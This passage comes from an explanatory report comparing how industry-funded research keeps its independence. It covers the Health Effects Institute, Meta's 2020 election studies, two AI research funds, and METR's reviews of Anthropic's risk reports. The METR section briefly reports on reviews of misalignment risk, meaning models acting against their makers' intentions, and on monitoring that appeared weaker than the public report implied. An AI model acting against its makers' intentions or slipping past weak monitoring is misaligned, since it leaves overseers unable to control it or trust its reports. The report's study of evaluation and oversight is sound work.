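That choice greatly affects the result for the newer experiments. If those two are counted as industry-funded, three of the 11 industry-funded experiments showed an effect (27 per cent), the same share as among the publicly funded ones. A supporter of firewalls could argue that industry money is harmless once a university stands in between. A sceptic could reply that a pattern that depends on two experiments is weak. Both points are fair, and two experiments are too few to settle the matter.

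The share of experiments reporting an effect also fell from 63 per cent in the older set to 36 per cent in the newer one, and the decline remained after the team adjusted for funding. Better equipment may be one reason, since volunteers in earlier experiments could sometimes have felt a phone's warmth or heard it buzz and known it was on. If so, some of the early effects were false positives, and part of the original funding gap came from errors in independent research.

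Research on genetic damage suggests the same. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety agency, summarises a review of 225 studies in which those with the best methods reported few or no effects of radio waves. The same two reviewers, Vijayalaxmi and Prihoda, also compared the studies by funder in *Funding Source, Quality of Publications and Outcome in Genetic Damage* (2019). They urged caution in interpreting the results because governments had funded more than half of the studies and industry far fewer.

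### What a company does to trust

People who hear about a study are more likely to ask who was involved than to check its randomisation. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested how much it matters to people who the partners are. They recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and described a planned study to them. The possible partners were Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. Each person saw one of the 15 possible combinations.

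The participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how fair they expected the research to be. The questions included whether the partners would hide important findings and whether they would use the best evidence. The first experiment had 526 participants and concerned the possible harms of small amounts of trans fats. The second had 627 participants and concerned the possible benefits of genetically modified grain.

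| Partners | Fairness, trans fats | Fairness, modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and the government agency | 4.17 | 4.14 |
| Government agency alone | 4.91 | 4.97 |
| All four partners | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| All except Kellogg's | 5.29 | 5.03 |

Across all the combinations, adding Kellogg's lowered the score by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Adding the campaign group raised it by 0.41 and 0.27. Adding the university had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance, and adding the government agency made almost no difference. People who expected less fairness were also less willing to use the results when choosing their own diet, and less likely to want the government to pay attention to the results.

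The pairing most like HEI's sponsors was a company with a government agency, and people rated it well below the agency alone. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because only 29 to 43 people saw each version being compared. The overall effect of including Kellogg's is much more certain because it uses data from everyone in the two experiments.

In a third experiment, 222 people explained their views in their own words. When Kellogg's was a partner, 77 per cent made a negative comment, compared with 28 per cent when it was not. About 30 per cent of those told about Kellogg's thought the other partners might keep it in check. They generally trusted the university to do this more than the government agency or the campaign group, and a few thought the company could easily manipulate the agency. This is awkward for HEI, which relies on a regulator to balance the companies.

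### Do safeguards win the trust back?

In *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, Besley, Zahry and colleagues (2019) went on to test three safeguards: an arm's-length contract giving the university's scientists sole control over the study's design, interpretation and publication; an independent advisory board; and a promise to publish all the data and analyses.

The first experiment, with 1,263 people, tested each safeguard separately. The contract raised the fairness score by 0.42 points and the board by 0.28. Open data raised it by 0.17, which could have been due to chance. Involving Kellogg's lowered the score by between 0.96 and 1.27 points, depending on the other partners.

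The second experiment, with 1,076 people, combined the safeguards. The university's partner was either Kellogg's or the campaign group.

| Safeguards described | University and Kellogg's | University and campaign group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.45 | 5.81 |
| Arm's-length contract | 4.88 | 5.51 |
| Advisory board | 4.61 | 5.91 |
| Open data | 5.17 | 5.68 |
| Contract and board | 4.81 | 5.73 |
| Contract and open data | 5.20 | 5.81 |
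| Board and open data | 4.76 | 5.63 |
| All three | 5.01 | 5.70 |

Without safeguards, the partnership with Kellogg's scored 1.36 points lower than the one with the campaign group. Adding one safeguard raised its score by 0.41 points on average, about 30% of the gap, and adding a second or third made almost no further difference. Open data did best in this experiment but worst in the previous one, so it is unclear from the two experiments which safeguard works best.

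These results suggest that a list of rules may not reassure the public, but the safeguards were weaker than HEI's. Participants read that researchers from every partner would carry out the study, so even those told about the contract knew that Kellogg's scientists would take part. The advisory board included industry members, who could advise on interpreting the results, whereas HEI bars sponsors' employees from its scientific committees. The descriptions also mentioned critics' complaints about conflicts of interest in earlier trans fat research, which probably made people more suspicious.

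### Why HEI's sponsors judge it differently

HEI's good standing with EPA and the car makers is compatible with the survey results, because the sponsors can judge HEI by its record, whereas the survey participants had only a few paragraphs about a fictional study.

Suppose an observer thinks a research body is equally likely to be honest or to have a 50% chance of burying each finding its sponsors dislike. The observer then learns of five such findings and sees the body publish them all. A dishonest body would do this only one time in 32, so the odds that the body is honest rise from even to 32 to 1. HEI's sponsors can judge it this way because they know which studies are under way. Someone reading about a new partnership would still put the odds at even, or lower if the company's name reminded them of tobacco, as it did for one participant.

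Government and industry are also each reassured by their veto over HEI's directors, but a person who distrusts both has no such veto. The sponsors' good opinion of HEI is partly due to selection, because companies that lose faith in it can leave.

Seeing a process first-hand may build trust among other people too. Besley and colleagues cite a survey of people who attended FDA advisory committee meetings. Those who considered the procedures fair were more satisfied and more willing to accept the outcome. But some may have called the procedures fair because they liked the outcome, so the survey does not show that watching a meeting builds trust.

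### The argument among the experts

Specialists in industry influence also disagree about HEI. At a National Academies workshop in December 2022, David Michaels accused diesel engine makers of paying consultants to turn the miners study's positive result into a negative one. But he also cited HEI, which engine makers help fund, as a good example of using industry money while balancing biases, according to the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023). He evidently objects less to companies funding research than to their controlling it.

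*Protection of Research Integrity* (National Academies, 2023) reports that Gary Ruskin, who runs the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, called a partnership like HEI "a nonstarter" for food and chemicals. He said corporate documents showed that Coca-Cola and other makers of ultraprocessed food promoted such partnerships to co-opt the public sector and limit regulation. If he is right about their motives, a firewall around each study would not be enough, because the companies would benefit from the partnership itself, whatever the studies found.

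Greenbaum argued that the more open a research body is about its funding and decisions, the more the public is likely to trust it. He said that when regulators or industry advocates quote HEI's findings selectively, HEI writes to them to explain what it did and did not conclude. Lisa Bero, an editor at Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, thought openness was not enough. In preliminary results from a survey of the public, people had not understood conflict-of-interest statements. She wanted independent researchers and funders to control a study from start to finish.

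Sunita Sah of Cornell University explained that disclosure works less well than hoped because, to use it properly, readers would have to know how far the money had shifted the result and discount it by that amount. Hardly anyone can do this. According to the National Academies' *Considering Models, Processes, and Principles to Protect Research Independence and Quality* (2023), she has also found that a penalty remains even when readers are confident the advice is good. That fits the survey experiments, in which much of the distrust remained despite safeguards.

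The cancer agency IARC had more success with an expert audience. After The Lancet warned in 2003 that even the appearance of commercial pressure could destroy the agency's credibility, IARC let scientists with conflicts of interest answer questions at its reviews but barred them from drafting the conclusions. In 2005 the editor of The Lancet Oncology called IARC's measures an important step towards restoring trust. However, the journal was helping to check the experts' declarations of interests, so its editor was not a fully independent judge.

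Glantz (2023), in *National Academies of Science Engineering and Medicine publishes informative report*, complained that the published proceedings did not address how regulators, the media and the public should allow for bias in the studies that industry submits. One speaker, Nicholas Chartres of the University of California, San Francisco, had suggested keeping such studies in evidence reviews but taking their funding into account. A reviewer who did this with jointly funded work would have to decide how much to allow for bias, and there are too few phone experiments to estimate this.

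Sah suggested letting researchers take industry money if they do not know which company it came from. She described a hospital that pooled companies' contributions for this purpose but then told the doctors which companies had paid and made them write thank-you letters. Bero had worked at two institutions that tried pooling, and companies withdrew from both, presumably because they would get neither recognition nor influence. HEI names its sponsors and consults them about its priorities, which gives companies a reason to keep paying but also shows the public that they are involved.

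## Has the model been tried for social media and AI?

Companies, governments and charities have tried parts of HEI's model for social media and artificial intelligence (AI), but four recent attempts each lack an important part of it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics control a set of studies of the 2020 US election but kept the data. AI companies and private donors pay for the AI Safety Fund, which the companies' own association now runs. The Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and charities, but its home page has no promise like HEI's to publish every result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has checked safety claims by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, but could not publish all the evidence it saw.

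Researchers depend more on companies for access when they study social media and AI than when they study air pollution. Anyone can put a monitor on a street corner, or buy a truck and test its exhaust, without asking the manufacturer. Outsiders can also survey Facebook users or question a public chatbot. But only Meta can change how Facebook ranks posts for thousands of people, and only an AI company can let anyone examine a model it has not released. For such studies, even a well-funded research body fully insulated from its funders' influence would need the company's help.

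### Who controlled the election studies?

After the 2016 election, many people wanted to know how social media was affecting American politics. They had reason to doubt an answer from Meta's employees alone, and outside academics could not get the data. In 2020 the employees and academics agreed to work together. Meta paid the research costs, including recruitment and payments to participants, but the academics took no money from Meta for themselves, their assistants or their universities.

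Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University picked 15 other academics, and Meta had no veto over their choices. They chose mainly people from Social Science One, an earlier project that gave researchers access to Facebook data. In an interview published as Hendrix's *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023), Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project, said that one could therefore call the group "pre-vetted by Meta".

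| Stage | Who had control? |
|---|---|
| Designing a study | The academic lead authors had the final say, but Meta could refuse on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds |
| Surveying participants | NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago |
| Holding the raw data | Meta |
| Running the first analyses | Usually Meta's researchers, while academics checked the code and results |
| Interpreting the results and writing the paper | The academic lead authors |
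| Reviewing the paper before publication | Meta could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information |

The teams registered their plans publicly before analysing the results, so neither side could drop an inconvenient measure unnoticed. One experiment, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, removed political advertisements from some participants' feeds for six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout. Other experiments removed reshared posts or showed the newest posts first. Wagner wrote that these changes "did not reduce polarization or improve political knowledge", and Meta quoted the passage in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

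In the advertising study, a processing error attached the wrong advertisement records to the Instagram users. By the time the researchers noticed, they had cut the links between the research data and people's accounts to protect privacy, so they could recover correct records for only 13 per cent of the users. The experimental results did not depend on those records, but a later auditor would have had the same difficulty.

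### "Independence by permission"

Wagner, who was not on Meta's payroll or a member of the academic team, attended more than 500 hours of meetings and read the project's internal documents. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that other companies and universities should not copy the arrangement, because the academics had "independence by permission".

Some academics wanted to invent features and test whether these reduced polarisation, but Meta allowed only experiments that removed or rearranged what Facebook already offered. The academics also could not load the raw data onto their own computers, as they normally would. Instead, they watched Meta's researchers work on a shared screen, or reran analyses inside Meta's system using data without names.

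The outside researchers also had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After the journal Science accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that the company could have provided network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

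Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. There was an innocent reason for this order, since experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data, and the academics agreed to it. But the first four papers, published in July 2023, produced headlines that largely cleared Facebook while at least 13 others were still to come. Only six had appeared by December 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

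Meta says the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". This fairly describes how they interpreted the data, but not how they got it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said the findings added to research showing little evidence that its platforms' main features alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and Science both objected that his claim went beyond the papers' findings. Wagner added that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause.

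### The feed that changed during the experiment

A more serious problem emerged a year later. One of the first four papers compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, with a chronological feed that showed the newest posts first. Untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9 per cent smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one, so the algorithm seemed to protect users from misinformation.

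But Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the earlier paper had not reported these changes. Using another Meta dataset, they found that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24 per cent after the election.

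By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for about 9 percentage points of the algorithm's published 41 per cent benefit. If 100 of every 1,000 posts in the newest-first feed came from untrustworthy sources, the published result implies about 59 in the ranked feed. The drop began on 3 November, about 40 days into the 90-day experiment. If the emergency changes lowered the number by 24 per cent from then on, the ranked feed would normally have averaged about 68, and the benefit would be about 32 per cent. A drop lasting the whole experiment would raise the 68 to about 78 and reduce the benefit to 22 per cent.

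The figure is uncertain because the two datasets count untrustworthy sources differently. A surge of misinformation after the election could also have hidden part of the emergency changes' effect. The academics had registered their plans in advance and controlled the final text, but neither safeguard could stop the product from changing while they tested it.

Bagchi and colleagues warn that a platform could change its feed to improve a study's results if it knew that researchers were studying it, though they do not accuse Meta of doing so. Road tests can expose a rigged car like Volkswagen's, but Meta still has not made public the timing and exact effects of most of its changes. Bagchi and colleagues want companies to disclose major changes to their algorithms, and point to the European Union's Digital Services Act as one law that could support independent audits.

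### Two funds for AI research

The AI Safety Fund dates from late 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it as founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Three philanthropic organisations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and the investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed. The fund has a little over $10 million in all, less than HEI receives in a year. It pays independent researchers to study the risks of the most advanced AI models and develop ways to test them.

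The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, administered the AI Safety Fund "independently" when the fund awarded its first grants, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The companies did not push Meridian out, but its closure left the fund without an independent administrator.

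The latest grant holders beat more than 100 other proposals in what the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* calls "a rigorous review process". The process may well be fair, but HEI's founders avoided this kind of arrangement, in which the association in charge belongs to the companies whose models the research may criticise and no government shares the cost.

The Alignment Project has a much wider group of sponsors. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched it in 2025 to support research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Its partners include Canadian and Australian government bodies, several charities, and four companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

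Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, or about a fifth of the total. That is a large share for one company, though much smaller than Meta's share of the election studies. The project's home page mentions an expert advisory board but does not explain who makes the final choice of grants, how much most sponsors gave, or whether researchers must publish all their results.

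Sponsors can also get closer to the researchers than HEI would allow. The Institute's staff offer to help shape projects and discuss ideas throughout. Private funders may invest in researchers' commercial work, which could give a sponsor a financial stake in a method that its own grant is funding someone to test. But the companies can supply computing power that few universities could afford.

This is less worrying than it would be at HEI, whose sponsors pay for studies that measure the harm their products do. The project mainly looks for ways to prevent dangerous behaviour by AI systems, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, and a company has good reason to want a method that works. A researcher could still embarrass a sponsor by showing that a safety method it relies on fails.

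The project also lacks HEI's five-year funding cycle. The Institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. It does expect to offer other academic grants.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR checks a company's own claims, so its work is more like HEI's reanalysis of the fine-particle studies than the research HEI usually funds. In both cases, outsiders examined confidential material and reported whether it supported the published conclusions.

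Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of one report, which argued that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). METR thought the evidence was inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its wording and small sample, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model.

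In October, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The section covered misalignment, the risk that a model will act against its makers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

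Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. Anthropic deserves credit for letting the criticism through. But a veto is a problem even if the company never uses it, because readers cannot know whether it has blocked some other review.

The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without a company veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can still make them leave out some sensitive information.

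METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to keep the information from helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

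Readers therefore know how much they must take on trust, but they cannot check it. HEI's reanalysis team also had to keep original records private, but it could publish all its methods and results. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of analysts would be most useful in such cases.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for this assessment but used free tokens (the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models), mostly to analyse data. Anthropic believes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

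An evaluator can have non-financial ties to the companies it evaluates. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

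METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which partly answers the first point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. But all three reviews of the risk reports ended by agreeing that the risk was low, so nobody has seen what would happen if METR disagreed. Gyges's point about access is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot send them away.

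The table compares these arrangements with HEI's main rules.

| HEI's rule | Election studies | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | METR's work on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and industry share the cost | No. Meta paid | No. Companies and private donors pay | Yes, with charities | No. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment |
| An independent committee chooses the studies | Partly. Academics had the final say on design, but Meta could refuse a study | Unclear. The companies' association runs the fund | Unclear. It has an expert advisory board | No. The reviews test claims that Anthropic has made |
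| Sponsors stay out of the research | No. Meta's staff held the data and ran many analyses | Grants go to independent researchers | Partly. Government staff can help shape projects | METR does its own analysis, but needs Anthropic's data |
| Separate experts judge the results | Yes. Journals reviewed the papers, and Wagner observed the process | Unclear | Unclear | METR is itself the outside reviewer |
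| Sponsors cannot hold back results | Mostly. Meta could protect confidential or personal information | Unclear | Unclear | No. Anthropic could veto the October review and cut evidence from the November assessment |

### Could an institute like HEI work for AI?

Anthropic has argued for something closer to HEI. In September 2026 it hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work directly but says the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, though neither source of funding yet exists for this purpose, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is also the biggest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has two business reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

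A pooled fund would deal with the first of those reasons. If its board chose the evaluators, no single company could dismiss an evaluator for a harsh report. The industry could afford it. Anthropic's billion dollars, spread evenly, comes to $200 million a year, about 15 times HEI's annual income.

Such a fund would depend heavily on each company because there are so few of them. An average manufacturer supplies at most about 2 per cent of HEI's income. If the four companies behind the AI Safety Fund paid half of an institute's budget in equal parts, each would supply 12.5 per cent, and the institute would know that losing one would leave a large gap in its budget. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of withdrawal, but it would not give researchers access to the companies' computers.

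Speed is another difficulty. HEI's carbon monoxide study was slow, but its results were still useful because the gas had not changed, whereas an AI company may replace a model within months. METR published its November assessment a week after finishing its work at Anthropic, which shows that outsiders can move quickly. But it did so without HEI's long process of competition, audit and separate review. An institute might do better to run quick checks on current models and save the slower process for questions that outlast them, such as whether a method of testing works.

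Secrecy would probably cause the worst disputes. HEI can measure exhaust without revealing car makers' trade secrets, but some of the best evidence about an AI model's risks also reveals how to build a better model. A pooled institute would hold such evidence from several rivals at once. It could adopt METR's rule of disclosing when a redaction affects a conclusion. It could also let a second team see the unredacted evidence, which would help with disputed interpretations, but the public would still have to trust people it did not choose.

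The government may also have its own reasons for wanting AI to succeed. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it described lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to adopting AI, and said that solving alignment would help keep Britain competitive. A government that hopes to use AI in its own services may welcome reassuring results as much as the companies do, which would recreate the weakness of the American alcohol trial. But a government that buys AI systems also has some bargaining power, and could refuse to buy from any company that does not give independent researchers access to its models.
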